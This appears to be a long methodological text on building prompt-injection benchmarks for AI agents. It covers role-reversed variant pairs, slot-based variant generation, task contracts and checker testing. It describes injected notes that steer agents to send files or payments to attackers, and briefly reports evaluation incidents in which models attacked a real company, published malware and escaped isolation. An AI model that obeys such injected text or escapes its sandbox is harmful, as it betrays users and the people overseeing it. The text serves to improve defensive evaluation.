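| Blocks every unfamiliar domain | Refuses (correct) | Refuses (wrong) |
| Allows only destinations from the request or record | Refuses (correct) | Allows (correct) |

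The pair works because a defence that looks only at the domain has to give the same verdict both times, and one of those verdicts is wrong. An ordinary new attack domain would catch a blocklist that lacks it, but a defence that blocks everything unfamiliar would pass. (If an unfamiliar domain appears only in the customer record, the result is the other way round.)

The benchmark has to score the two variants as a pair. A blocklist gets half of the verdicts in the table right but no complete pair, so scoring each verdict separately would make it look partly successful. This rule comes from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020). A contrast set is a test example plus slightly edited versions that usually have a different correct answer, such as a photograph's description with "dogs" changed to "cats". A model counts as consistent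 on a set only if it answers every example in it correctly. Across ten datasets, models scored up to 25% lower on the edited examples than on the originals.

Gardner and colleagues recommend that experts write the edits by hand, because a program can't easily identify which change to a sentence will reverse its correct label. Agent benchmarks are easier to edit automatically because where an address appears determines whether the agent may use it, so a program can swap two addresses and derive the correct result.

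Passing a pair doesn't prove that a defence checks authority properly. Gardner and colleagues make the same point about contrast sets, which can reveal faults but can't rule them out. If the agent always reads the customer record before the ticket, for example, a defence could pass by trusting whichever address comes first, so some pairs should reverse the reading order.

Pairs of variants can also test the weakness in NOMOS. Both variants would have the same payee in the transaction history, but the payment request would come from the user in one and from an injection in the other. NOMOS would allow both payments, according to Yu and colleagues' description of its rules.

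### From small changes to large ones

These changes form a rough order, from those that leave almost everything in place to those that replace the whole test.

| Step | Example in the billing test | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| New value, same format | C-7318 for C-1042, or a new attacker domain | The defence has stored the old value |
| New format | CUST/0007318 for C-1042 | It relies on the shape of the old values |
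| Role-reversed pair | The account manager and the attacker exchange domains | It judges a value without regard to its source |
| Rewording | The note asks for a "backup copy" instead of a "transfer" | It matches phrases from the development attacks |
| Changed tools | The agent can share a file by link as well as by email | It guards one tool and misses another with the same effect |
| New scenario | A travel agent handles bookings and passports | Any of the above, or difficulty with the new task |

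The last row shows why a designer should make the changes separately at first. A new scenario brings new values, wording and tools, so a failure there has many possible causes. Aleksandrov and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared agents working alone with agents that also dealt with a simulated user. The ASR rose from 26.9% to 41.1%, but the second setting also added rounds of conversation and more ways for the simulated environment to change. They say finding the cause would require experiments that vary one component at a time.

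CoSec is a good model for the rewording step. It has seven versions of each of its four kinds of attack. When the attacker asks the agent directly, for example, the versions include a false claim of approval, an appeal to urgency and a request for a "safe" summary. For a given setting, all seven keep the same information owner, protected information, destination and legitimate task. If an agent refuses the urgent request but complies with the one that falsely claims approval, the difference can't come from a different secret or recipient.

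The same design makes CoSec unsuitable for detecting memorised values. Its 112 scenarios with fixed group membership use only four combinations of people, communities and documents. A defence that had stored the four forbidden destinations could do well however the attacker phrased the request. Chen, Dong and colleagues vary the attack rather than these values, but a test for parameter overfitting has to change the values and keep the attack the same.

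DUMA-Bench includes a smaller example of rewording. An email assistant retrieves a message containing hostile instructions, which are meant to activate when a request contains certain words. One task replaces a trigger word such as "payment" with "audit". Scoring the same task with the original word too would show whether the replacement mattered. The results by domain can't show this, because they combine the reworded task with six others that differ in more than their wording. Another part of DUMA-Bench offers the agent an unapproved export tool with a harmless-sounding name, quick_export, which is an example of the changed-tools step.

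After testing each change separately, the designer should combine them, because one shortcut can hide the weakness of another. Suppose a defence has a blocklist of domains and a classifier that recognises the phrase "transfer the exported file". If only the domain changes, the classifier still stops the attack, and if only the phrase changes, the blocklist does. The defence passes both tests but fails when the domain and the phrase change together.

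## Generating the variants

Once the designer knows which values to change, a program can produce the variants. The designer could edit two or three copies by hand, but one address may occur in half a dozen files, and missing a single occurrence can change the score. The program starts from a finished test, such as the billing export, and works in six steps.

```
# Once per template
template = replace_values_with_slots(original_test)        # 1
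links    = record_rules_between_slots(template)            # 2

# Once per variant
for attempt in 0, 1, 2, ...:
    rng    = random_generator(seed, template.id, variant_number, attempt)
    values = draw_from_pools(template.slots, rng)          # 3
    values = fill_linked_slots(values, links)
    if values satisfy links: leave the loop
files       = substitute(template.files, values)           # 4
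environment = build_from_empty(files)                      # 5
run_checks(files, environment)                             # 6
save(seed, variant_number, attempt, values, files)
```

### Slots, and everywhere a value can occur

A *typed slot* is a named gap in the test that takes a particular kind of value, such as an email address for the attacker. *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) uses slots to generate false clues for hacking exercises in which an agent has to find a secret string in a web application. One template has a slot for a path, which the generator fills with /admin/console/login to lure the agent to a decoy page.

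Filling slots is more reliable than replacing old text with new. Replacing C-104, for example, also changes the first part of C-1042. If the program tries to swap two domains by replacing every harbor-accounts.example with billing-archive.example and then doing the reverse, every address at either domain ends up at harbor-accounts.example.

The slots have to cover every place where a value occurs, including files that the agent never sees.

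| Place | Values in the billing test | Result if the generator misses it |
|---|---|---|
| User request | Customer ID, export folder | The agent exports the old customer's invoices |
| Environment data | Customer ID in the invoice files, ticket number | The new customer has no invoices |
| Attack text | Customer ID, attacker's address | The note refers to a missing file or the old address |
| Trusted records | Customer ID, account manager's address | The summary goes to the old manager |
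| Deployment policy | Folders the agent may write to | The agent cannot write to the new folder |
| Checker | All of the above except the ticket number | It overlooks an attack or fails a completed task |
| Reference solution | Customer ID, folder, manager's address | It no longer solves the task |

In CoSec, Chen, Dong and colleagues store the protected values, and the recipients who may and may not receive them, in a separate private file for the evaluator. A designer who searched only the agent's workspace would miss it. It is safer to generate everything from a single record. In StakeBench, a benchmark for web agents presented in *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), each attack template contains all the information needed to set up, run and score the attack. The programs behind *HarnessSafe* (2026) likewise generate the prompts, folder layouts, files and locations of planted secrets from one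 design.

To find values that the slots don't cover, the designer can fill every slot with a distinctive marker, such as ZZ-SLOT-01, and search the result for the original values. The search must cover PDFs, databases and encoded text as well as plain files. It is best to do this before making role-reversed pairs, because both variants of a pair contain the same addresses, so a search for leftover values would not reveal the ones outside the slots.

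### Links between slots

Filling each slot independently would break the test, because the customer ID has to be the same in the request, the record, the invoices, the attack note and the checker. The program computes values that depend on the ID, such as an export folder that ends in it, instead of drawing them. The environment also has to contain a record and invoices for whichever customer the program draws.

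Some values in a variant must stay distinct from each other. If the attacker's address matched the account manager's, the note would only ask the agent to send the file to an authorised recipient. If the new customer ID already belonged to someone else in the simulated database, the request would be ambiguous. Golinelli and colleagues' generator rejects false paths that match a path in the real solution or repeat another false path in the same exercise. They point out that such checks can't prove that an exercise still means the same thing. The authoring procedure in *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' stored memories, assigns identifiers to cases and workspaces only after a search for collisions.

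The designer has to record deliberate collisions as exceptions. For example, a test of whether a policy keeps two tenants' customers apart needs both tenants to have a customer numbered C-1042.

### Pools and seeds

A *typed pool* is the set of values from which the program fills slots of one type. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, provide a well-documented example, although they study a different problem. ProbeID checks whether a tool still behaves as it did when someone approved it, by sending it inputs and comparing its responses with stored ones. For a study of 38 tools, they drew inputs from pools with a fixed share of invalid or unknown values, including these:

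| Input | Valid values | Share of other draws |
|---|---|---|
| File path | Seven files and four folders | 15% missing, 10% outside the workspace |
| Time zone | 30 standard names | 10% invalid or invented |
| City | 30 names | 10% invalid or invented |
| Database table | Two tables | 30% random names |
| Branch type | Local, remote or all | 10% random strings |

ProbeID also has to compare the errors that tools return for invalid inputs. In a security benchmark, however, an unknown customer ID would make the user's task impossible and lower utility for every defence. Such an ID belongs in a separate variant, where the agent should report the missing customer and export nothing.

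ProbeID's results also show that checks can miss a faulty tool when the generated values refer to nothing. In another experiment, Chen, Zhang and colleagues replaced a tool that does calculations on stored arrays of numbers with one that returned wrong answers. Their generator invented names for arrays that didn't exist, so both tools gave the same error message. The replacement passed every check and went on giving agents wrong answers. An attack note that mentions a non-existent file would be just as uninformative.

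Pools can also be too small. Eight of the 38 tools had fewer than 16 distinct inputs, so every sample repeated the same few calls, and the researchers reported those tools separately. A designer should therefore count distinct variants as well as draws.

In the billing test, the account manager's domain and the attacker's should come from the same pool. With separate pools, a defence could learn to tell the domains apart by style. The attacker domains used so far, billing-archive.example and ledger-copy.example, have this weakness because both suggest a place for stored copies.

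Five slots with 20 possible values each would give 3.2 million variants, too many to run. HarnessSafe uses rules fixed before the evaluation to choose which combinations to build. Another option is to draw a modest random sample and record the *seed*, the number that determines the draws, so that the program can repeat them.

Golinelli and colleagues calculate a separate seed for each instance from a global seed, the template's name, the instance number and the number of retries, so adding a tenth variant leaves the other nine unchanged. If all instances shared one sequence of random draws, an extra draw near the start would change everything after it. The seed alone isn't a sufficient record, because any later change to a pool can change the values the seed produces. AgentLSD therefore also saves the completed files and an index of their seeds. The files should be identical byte for byte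 if someone repeats the run.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues obtained their seed from the operating system only after they had fixed the study's design, so they couldn't tailor the design to the random draws. The seed for held-out variants must also stay secret, because anyone with the generator and the seed can recreate the variants.

### Substituting and rebuilding

The generator should count the replacements it makes and stop if the number differs from what was expected. In the billing test, the attacker's address occurs in both the attack note and the checker, so the generator should stop if it fills in only one of them. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) applies a similar rule in a study of policies for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Liu removes security checks from copies of a program to see which attacks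 then succeed, and the experiment stops if any edit matches the code more or fewer times than expected.

The program then builds the environment from scratch, because editing the previous one can leave old values in a cache or search index. If a search index still held the old customer record, the agent would try to send the summary to the previous account manager. Defence B would block this because the current record no longer contains that address, and the lost utility would look like a fault in the defence.

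Leftovers of this kind are common when programs build tests. *BenchMeUp* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents build programming benchmarks inside isolated software environments called containers. In 108 of 198 cases, a stage that had worked in the agent's container failed in a fresh one, most often because the build relied on something the agent had installed or left behind. ProbeID had a similar problem with a tool that adds to a running total on each call. When checks shared a session, the unchanged tool failed to match its own stored responses in all 30 trials. Starting a fresh server for each check fixed this.

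A fresh build can introduce unintended changes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that three tools returned different error messages after a reinstallation, even though their servers' version numbers hadn't changed. This was probably because nobody had pinned the version of a supporting library. Saving an image of the complete container avoids this problem, and the program can insert each variant's values into a copy of that image.

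Each run also needs a fresh copy of the environment. Golinelli and colleagues start every trial in a new container on its own private network, with a new secret string for the agent to find. The service that checks answers holds the same string. File names and settings that the agent can read shouldn't reveal the kind of variant, as a folder called heldout-3-reversed would.

Finally, the program confirms that no empty slots or unintended old values remain, that the files have the right format and that the reference solution still works. These checks don't show whether the variant is as fair a test as the original.

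### Two faults that look like results

Most substitution mistakes produce an obvious error, such as a missing file. Mistakes in the checker or the deployment policy are harder to notice because the test still runs and returns a plausible score.

Suppose the generator changes the attacker's domain to ledger-copy.example in the ticket note, while the checker still looks for messages to billing-archive.example. Defence A doesn't have the new domain on its list, so it lets the file go out. The checker finds nothing at the old address and records a failed attack. Defence A's ASR is zero on the new variant, and the designer wrongly concludes that the defence doesn't depend on stored domains.

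A *deployment policy* that still contains the old folder causes the opposite error. The organisation running the agent supplies this policy to set the agent's permissions, which in the billing test are the folders it may write to. If a variant moves the export to a new folder but the policy still allows only /exports/C-1042, the agent can't complete the task, and utility falls to zero with either defence. The designer might report this as parameter overfitting, although the outdated value is in the test, not the defence.

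The generator should update the deployment policy but never the defence's own files. If a defence's developers hard-coded /exports/C-1042, updating that path would hide the overfitting that the variant is meant to expose. To separate the two, the benchmark can specify which settings a defence receives on each run. Everything else counts as part of the defence and stays unchanged.

A policy can also contain too much information. Liu tested two tool-call policies on AgentDojo tasks and gave both the permitted write operations and their recipients, taken from the reference solution for each environment. The policies blocked all ten calls aimed at the attacker's goal, but Liu describes these permissions as an idealised input. If a benchmark supplied them in every variant, even a plain allowlist would pass, because the designer would already have identified the right recipient. The deployment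 policy should contain only what an administrator could know before the user makes the request.

Such exact permissions also block legitimate work. In Liu's follow-up experiment, agents completed 68 of 69 attack-free tasks without a policy, compared with 60 of 68 and 59 of 67 under the two policies. In the first experiment, the policies blocked 40 calls that weren't aimed at the attacker's goal. Fifteen of these differed from the reference solution in a date or time, and eight in a title. Giving such a field a new value can lower utility just because the agent words a title differently.

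### The billing test in four variants

The table shows one development variant of the billing test and three held-out variants. The verdicts assume that the model tries to send the summary to the account manager and the exported file to the attacker. Both defences allow the export to the folder named in the request.

| | Development | Held-out 1 | Held-out 2 | Held-out 3 (role-reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
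| Customer ID | C-1042 | C-1042 | C-7318 | C-1042 |
| Export folder | /exports/C-1042 | /exports/C-1042 | /billing/out/C-7318 | /exports/C-1042 |
| Account manager | accounts@ harbor-accounts.example | accounts@ harbor-accounts.example | accounts@ invoice-vault.example | accounts@ billing-archive.example |
| Attacker | accounts@ billing-archive.example | accounts@ ledger-copy.example | accounts@ northquay.example | accounts@ harbor-accounts.example |
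| Ticket number | T-5581 | T-5581 | T-6120 | T-5581 |
| Defence A: summary | Allows (correct) | Allows (correct) | Allows (correct) | Refuses (wrong) |
| Defence A: file to attacker | Refuses (correct) | Allows (wrong) | Allows (wrong) | Allows (wrong) |
| Defence B: summary | Allows (correct) | Allows (correct) | Allows (correct) | Allows (correct) |
| Defence B: file to attacker | Refuses (correct) | Refuses (correct) | Refuses (correct) | Refuses (correct) |

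Held-out 1 changes only the attacker's domain, so defence A's failure there must come from its list. Held-out 2 changes every value. It also gives the account manager the more suspicious-sounding domain, which would expose a defence that judges domains by their names.

Held-out 3 swaps the two addresses in the development variant. Both begin with "accounts@", so swapping the domains swaps the complete addresses and leaves no other clue to which one is the attacker's. Defence A now makes both possible mistakes, blocking the message to the account manager and letting the file go to the attacker. Swapping the addresses in held-out 1 would reveal less about Defence A, because neither domain is on its list and it would allow both messages either way.

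The altered version of defence B, which stores the account manager's address in the policy, passes the development variant and held-out 1 but blocks the summary in held-out 2. In held-out 3 it blocks the summary and also sends the file to the attacker, who now has the stored address.

### ID formats, paths and identity

New values have to satisfy the same rules as the old ones, or the software may reject them before the defence has any effect. Many account and card numbers, for example, end in a *check digit*, which is calculated from the other digits so that software can catch typing errors. The Luhn formula, which payment cards use, doubles every second digit from the right, starting with the last digit before the check digit. It subtracts 9 from any result above 9, adds everything up and chooses the check digit that brings the total to a multiple of ten. For 7318, the digits contribute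 7, 6, 1 and 7, which makes 21, so the check digit is 9 and the full number is 73189.

When an account number ends in a check digit, the generator should draw the other digits at random and calculate the last one from them. A random final digit would be wrong nine times out of ten. If the attacker's account number were invalid, the bank tool would reject the payment, and the benchmark might count the failed attack as a success for the defence.

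Different file paths can refer to the same place. `/exports/C-1042`, `/exports/./C-1042` and `/exports/old/../C-1042` normally all lead to one folder, because a single dot means the current folder and two dots mean the one above. The generator should store each path in its simplest form, called its *normalised* form, and the checker should normalise the agent's path before comparing the two. Otherwise, the checker will fail an agent that writes to the right folder using a longer path. Separate variants can use the longer forms to test whether a defence recognises them.

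Normalising a path's text doesn't resolve symbolic links, file-system entries that point to another location. During Chen, Zhang and colleagues' study, someone renamed a folder on the test machine and left a link in its place. A file tool with unchanged settings then listed two permitted folders instead of one. Rebuilding from a fixed container image prevents such accidents, and the checker can use the file system to resolve a path to its actual location.

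Ordinary attacks may not show whether a defence checks which resource a call will actually reach or trusts the caller's description of it. One of Liu's policies looks up the real resource and ignores the description. With this step removed, none of the study's 18 attacks succeeded, but a separate test in which the description and the real resource disagreed led to an unauthorised read. A benchmark needs some variants with this kind of conflict. Without them, a defence that trusts the description will score as well as one that checks the resource.

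The designer also has to decide when two names identify the same person. OpenAgentFlow treated email addresses that differed only in capital letters as different, which can let a leak through. Liu replayed 241 writes that the two policies had blocked, this time ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces in names and addresses. No verdicts changed, but a separate diagnostic case showed that this looser comparison can accept a different recipient as the authorised one.

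Whether two values that differ only in capitals count as the same depends on the system. Domain names are not case-sensitive. Email standards allow the part before the @ to be case-sensitive, but most providers ignore case there. Some applications treat "Ana" and "ana" as two users. The simulated mail tool, the deployment policy and the checker should all follow the same rule, and the benchmark should state it. Unless a variant is meant to test this rule, the generator should reject any pair of values that differ only in capitals or spaces.

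### Reserved domains and isolated networks

Every domain in the billing test ends in .example, which RFC 2606, an internet standards document from 1999, reserves for documentation and examples. Nobody can own ledger-copy.example, so a message sent outside the test has no real recipient. RFC 2606 also reserves .test, .invalid and .localhost, as well as example.com, example.net and example.org. RFC 6761, from 2013, prohibits registrars from selling these names and sets out how software should treat them. For instance, a lookup of a name ending in .invalid should fail at once, and .localhost should lead back to the same machine.

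However, a reserved ending marks the case as a test. AgentTrust's four benchmark rules include one for exfil.example, and a blocklist could refuse the whole .example ending. If trusted contacts also use .example, such a blocklist wouldn't score well because it would block the summary too. But a model could still recognise the ending and behave differently, perhaps by ignoring the attack or treating the leak as harmless.

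Ordinary-looking domain names avoid that clue, but they may belong to a real company or be available for anyone to register later. A designer can buy the domains or run the test in an isolated network, where a local name server directs those domains to a simulated mailbox. Liu ran real MCP tools, including a web browser, in a separate network with a local receiver for anything they sent. Liu also tested the isolation, and all 151 attempts to reach an outside address failed.

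Recent failures show why that test matters. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that test machines had internet access by mistake. As a result, Claude attacked a real company whose domain matched a fictional target's name in one test, and published malware under a made-up package name in another. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped an isolated environment through an unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

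The agents in Anthropic's tests were told to break into systems, so such accidents are more likely there than in an office benchmark with a simulated mailbox. But reserved domains alone wouldn't have prevented the malware incident, because the invented name was for a software package on a public registry. A designer has to check every kind of name that a tool could use outside the test.

Reserved domain names, such as those ending in .example, are better for development variants that other people will download and run on their own machines. Ordinary-looking names are more realistic for held-out variants, which the designer runs in a tested, isolated network. The designer can also run the development variants in that network with ordinary-looking names, so that different endings don't affect the comparison. Running some variants twice, with only the ending changed, would show whether .example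 affects the score.

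## Checking that each variant is a fair test

A generated variant can have valid files and a working reference solution and still be a poor test. The new values may have changed what the user is asking for, or the agent may never open the file that contains the attack. A designer has to rule out such faults before comparing scores on the old and new values, because a difference could come from the tests instead of the defence.

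### Task contracts

Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as the Same Task?*, propose an *executable task contract*, a machine-readable statement of what defines a task. For an agent that pays an invoice, the contract lists facts that must not change (such as the amount), relations that must not change (which payee the invoice names) and the outcome the user has authorised. It also specifies which edits a test may make and which ways of completing the task count. A program then makes four checks on each edited test before any agent runs:

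- *Well-formed*: the test still has all its required fields.
- *Permitted edit*: only the parts that the contract allows to change have changed.
- *Same task*: the protected facts, relations and authorised outcome are the same as before.
- *Feasible*: at least one accepted plan still reaches the original outcome.

A variant is valid only if it passes all four checks. Let z be the original test and z′ the variant, and let P be the protected facts, R the relations and Q the authorised outcome. The same-task check requires P(z′) = P(z), R(z′) = R(z) and Q(z′) ≡ Q(z), where ≡ means that both tests accept the same outcomes. The feasibility check always uses Q(z), so an edit can't make a task feasible by redefining success.

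The table applies the checks to an invoice that names payee A, under a contract that allows changes to the invoice's note field and to the payment routes.

| Edit | Valid? | A check it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile note asks the agent to pay B | Yes | None |
| The usual payment route stops working, but an approved backup remains | Yes | None |
| The hostile text is in a field that the test may not edit | No | Permitted edit |
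| The invoice names B instead of A | No | Same task |
| A required field is missing | No | Well-formed |
| No approved payment route works | No | Feasible |

The hostile note is a valid test even if it persuades the agent to pay B, because the correct payee is still A.

How well a contract works depends on which facts it lists. Shahriyar and colleagues judged the same 192 edited tests under three contracts. A contract that accepted only the usual route allowed 64 of them, and one that also accepted the backup allowed 80. A deliberately faulty contract that ignored the recipient allowed 128, and the extra 48 all changed or added a recipient. A designer who has already sorted a test's values by role has most of the information needed to write a contract.

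### What invalid tests do to a score

Shahriyar and colleagues measured the effect on 96 tasks in email, payments, calendars and access control, with 32 for development and 64 for testing. Each task had 28 versions: the original, 13 harmless edits, 10 hostile notes, two substitutions that changed the task (such as a new payee) and two deletions that broke the record. Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters ran every version of the 64 test tasks, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a warning not to trust notes, producing 14,336 stored runs. The researchers then scored the same runs under different rules for which tests count, so any difference in score comes from the rule.

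One of these rules uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. It accepts any well-formed test whose embedding is within a set distance of the original's. Shahriyar and colleagues chose the distance so that 95% of the harmless development edits passed. Across four embedding models, using one of their two distance measures, the rule accepted 75–100% of the substitutions that changed the task and rejected 24–45% of the valid hostile notes. Adding a note can move the embedding further than replacing a payee, even though only replacing the payee changes the task.

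The next table shows how many of the 64 tasks had at least one successful attack under the ordinary prompt. Its threshold is based on the MiniLM embedding model and the other distance measure.

| Model | Threshold only | Threshold and contract | Contract only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Mistral | 64 | 26 | 48 |
| Qwen3 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Granite | 64 | 46 | 61 |

Mistral appeared vulnerable on every task, but on 38 of them the only successes came from substitutions. The count of 26 understates its vulnerability because the threshold also excluded 367 of the 640 valid hostile notes. Including all the valid notes raises the count to 48.

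Every task still had a successful valid attack, so the Qwen models' totals didn't change. The problem is clearer in individual runs. In a comparison with the first distance measure, Qwen2.5 had 334 successful attacks under the threshold rule and 206 when the contract was also applied. The contract removed all 128 substitutions and no other attacks. In those runs, the agent may simply have followed the altered records.

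Shahriyar and colleagues deliberately built these faults into the tasks, so the results don't show how common invalid tests are in other benchmarks. They also don't show that a designer needs all four checks, because dropping any one of them would have left the same set of valid tests. In a separate exercise on four simulated workflows, the researchers did produce edits that violated only one part of the contract.

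### Why new values don't have to change the task

The same-task check, applied literally, would reject most held-out variants. For example, the second held-out variant of the billing test changes the customer, export folder and account manager, all of which a contract would protect.

Unlike an invalid payee swap, a parameter variant changes the record and the checker together, so following the record remains correct. When Shahriyar and colleagues changed the payee in a record, the checker still required a payment to the old one, so an agent that correctly followed the record would fail.

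The check can allow for this by comparing the two tests after a consistent renaming. Let r be a one-to-one mapping that pairs each old value with a new one of the same type. The variant is then the same task *up to renaming* if:

- P(z′) = r(P(z))
- R(z′) = r(R(z))
- Q(z′) ≡ r(Q(z))

The feasibility check changes in the same way, so an accepted plan must reach r(Q(z)). This condition extends Shahriyar and colleagues' definition, but it does not appear in their paper and their experiments don't test it. If r leaves every value unchanged, the condition is the same as their original check.

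The payee swap still fails. The record now names B instead of A, so the relations match only if r turns A into B. The expected outcome should then be a payment to B, but the checker still requires a payment to A. A role-reversed pair passes because r exchanges the two addresses in the record, the attack note and the checker.

Because r has to be one-to-one, the account manager and the attacker can't end up with the same address. Some of the tests described earlier don't meet the condition because they change more than the values. Giving two tenants the same customer number merges two values, and moving the attacker's account into the transaction history changes a relation. Both tests are useful, but they are different tasks, so each needs its own contract and a development version to compare it with.

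A program can check the renaming by swapping old and new values throughout the variant, in both directions at once, and comparing each file with the original. Any remaining difference is unintended. The swap has to go both ways to catch values that were never renamed. Suppose one invoice still says C-1042 after the customer has become C-7318. Changing only C-7318 back to C-1042 would produce a perfect match and hide the error, whereas a two-way swap turns the leftover C-1042 into C-7318, which doesn't match the original. This method also finds leftovers in role-reversed pairs, where a search for old values can't.

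### Replaying the reference solution

*Reference replay* runs the saved solution on the edited test and checks whether it still completes the task. For a parameter variant, the saved tool calls first need the new values. A successful replay shows that at least one plan works.

Shahriyar and colleagues tested how much more can be learned from replaying a saved solution. They used 16 small simulated tasks for which a program could search every possible solution, and no AI agent took part. Each task had a primary route and an approved backup, and the saved solution used the primary route.

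| Edit | Tests | Replay succeeds | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Harmless note | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Primary route disabled | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Primary route renamed | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Both routes disabled | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Test also accepts an extra recipient | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Of the 96 tests, 64 were valid, but replay succeeded on only 32 of those. The other 32 could still be solved by the backup route, which the saved solution didn't use. Replay also succeeded on 16 tests in which the task had changed, so the replay result alone doesn't show whether a test is valid.

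A failed replay is more informative for a parameter variant, because renaming values should leave every route in place. The designer should treat the failure as a fault until they find another explanation.

For example, in AgentDojo's Slack environment, one of the places where a test can insert attack text is also a channel identifier, which later tool calls use to find the channel. When Shahriyar and colleagues added text at every permitted place, 40 of 132 replays failed because the saved calls no longer addressed the original channel. All of them succeeded once the contract protected the identifier. A format check would not have caught the problem because the altered identifier was still well-formed.

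### Attacks that damage the task

Attack text can also overwrite information that the user's task needs. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that this had happened to a bill in AgentDojo. The agent sent the attacker 0.01, then asked the user for the bill's details. When the researchers put the attack text after the bill instead, the agent made both payments. The attack succeeded both times, but in the faulty version the agent was also marked as failing the user's task.

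This kind of fault can distort utility while barely affecting the ASR. The corrections to AgentDojo raised GPT-4o's utility under attack by 11 points, but its ASR only changed from 34.2% to 34.3%.

*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into injection benchmarks and automates the check. The toolkit requires that the text marking the insertion point occurs exactly once, that structured data still parses, and that the values the user's task depends on survive. It repeats these checks after inserting the final attack text, because a quotation mark in that text could break a valid file.

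Wang and colleagues also apply an *owner-authority rule*, under which an edit counts as an injection only if it would make the agent do something that the text's owner has no right to decide. A company may change the amount on its own bill, so an agent that pays the new amount has not been hijacked. Job applicants may describe their qualifications in a résumé, but they can't instruct the agent to hire them. In the billing test, a new address in the customer record is a legitimate update, while a request in the ticket note to send the file to that address is an attack. The toolkit uses a language model to apply this rule and accepts the attack if the model can't decide, so a person should review those cases.

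A benchmark's own setup can also help an attack succeed. Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful if the agent uses one of the attacker's tools, but it added those tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely, GPT-4o's ASR under the benchmark's combined attack fell from 67.5% to 9.25%, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell only from 62.6% to 52.9%. The size of the error varies so much between models that subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the published scores.

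### Testing the checker with scripted runs

A designer can test the checker without a language model by running tool calls whose correct verdicts are already known. Five scripts cover the main faults in the billing test:

| Scripted run | User's task | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| No tool calls | Not completed | Failed |
| Export the invoices and send the summary | Completed | Failed |
| The same, plus a second harmless message to the account manager | Completed | Failed |
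| Export the invoices and send them to the attacker, with no summary | Not completed | Succeeded |
| Export the invoices, send the summary and send the file to the attacker | Completed | Succeeded |

An agent can score well on some benchmarks by doing nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, while an agent based on GPT-4o passes 35%. Some of those tasks involve requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counts an empty response as a correct refusal.

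Running the user's task alone shows whether the checker counts normal work as an attack. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited an unnamed benchmark that recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted, regardless of what the agent did with it. Many user tasks needed the same tool. When Shaw rescored 258 stored runs by the content of the tool calls, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

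The script with a second harmless message would expose a checker that, like the one in AgentDojo, fails the agent for sending an extra message. The two scripts that send the file to the attacker would expose a checker that still looks for the old domain. The last script is also needed because an agent can carry out both the user's task and the attacker's, as happened in 186 of Shahriyar and colleagues' AgentDojo runs.

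### Whether the agent sees the attack

If the agent never reads the attack text, the run counts as a failed attack but doesn't show whether the agent would have resisted. *Exposure* is the share of attacked runs in which the tool output shown to the model contains the injected text. In Shahriyar and colleagues' AgentDojo experiment, exposure was only 42% (1,089 of 2,592 runs). The agents were small models that, even without an attack, completed only two to six of the 12 banking tasks, depending on the model and prompt, so some may have gone wrong before they reached the injected text.

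A benchmark can also fail to deliver an attack. In the benchmark Shaw audited, 39 of 43 attack texts never entered the environment because the description of where to put them didn't match any of four fixed phrases. The benchmark ran those tests anyway and counted them as attacks. Shaw's corrected version stops before the run if the location doesn't exist, if the user's task gives the agent no reason to read it, or if no tool call could satisfy the attacker's success condition.

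Attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 62.8% of the time in the original benchmark and never in the corrected one, although the model opened the source of the attack in 41 of 43 cases. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections, because most of the attacks in the corrected version had never reached the model before, and the original version had mostly repeated one crude attack. Shaw warns that a cruder or better-adapted attack might still succeed.

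Unequal exposure can look like a difference in security. Suppose an agent obeys half of the attacks it reads. If it reads 80% of the attacks in the development variants and 50% in the held-out variants, its ASR will be 40% on the first set and 25% on the second, even though it is equally easy to mislead in both. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) recommends stating the denominator of every attack rate and reporting the end-to-end rate beside any intermediate one. Here, that means reporting the ASR both for all attacked runs and for only those runs in which the agent read the attack.

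To decide whether to accept a variant, the designer should measure exposure with no defence running. Some classifiers remove hostile text before the agent sees it, so treating those runs as unexposed would hide the defence's success.

### Comparable difficulty

A variant can pass all these checks and still be harder than the original, for instance because its account number is longer. To look for such effects, the designer runs an undefended agent on both the development and the held-out variants, using the same code. Utility without attack, exposure and ASR should all be similar. (The same runs later provide the baseline for scoring a defence.)

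Evaluators should define "similar" before the runs begin and plan enough runs to test for it. Shaw calculates that detecting a fall in ASR from 60% to 35% with 80% probability requires 62 attack scenarios per condition. Detecting smaller differences requires many more. With an ASR near 50% and 400 independent runs on each set, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about plus or minus seven percentage points. Running more variants is more useful than repeating one variant many times, because the repeats all share the same values.

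The agent should also resist some attacks but not others. At least one valid attack succeeded against Qwen2.5 on each of Shahriyar and colleagues' 64 tasks, while one of Shaw's 43 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra, a more capable model. Results at or near the maximum or minimum make it hard to tell whether another set is easier or harder. Using two or more models also helps, because a value that is awkward for one may be easy for another.

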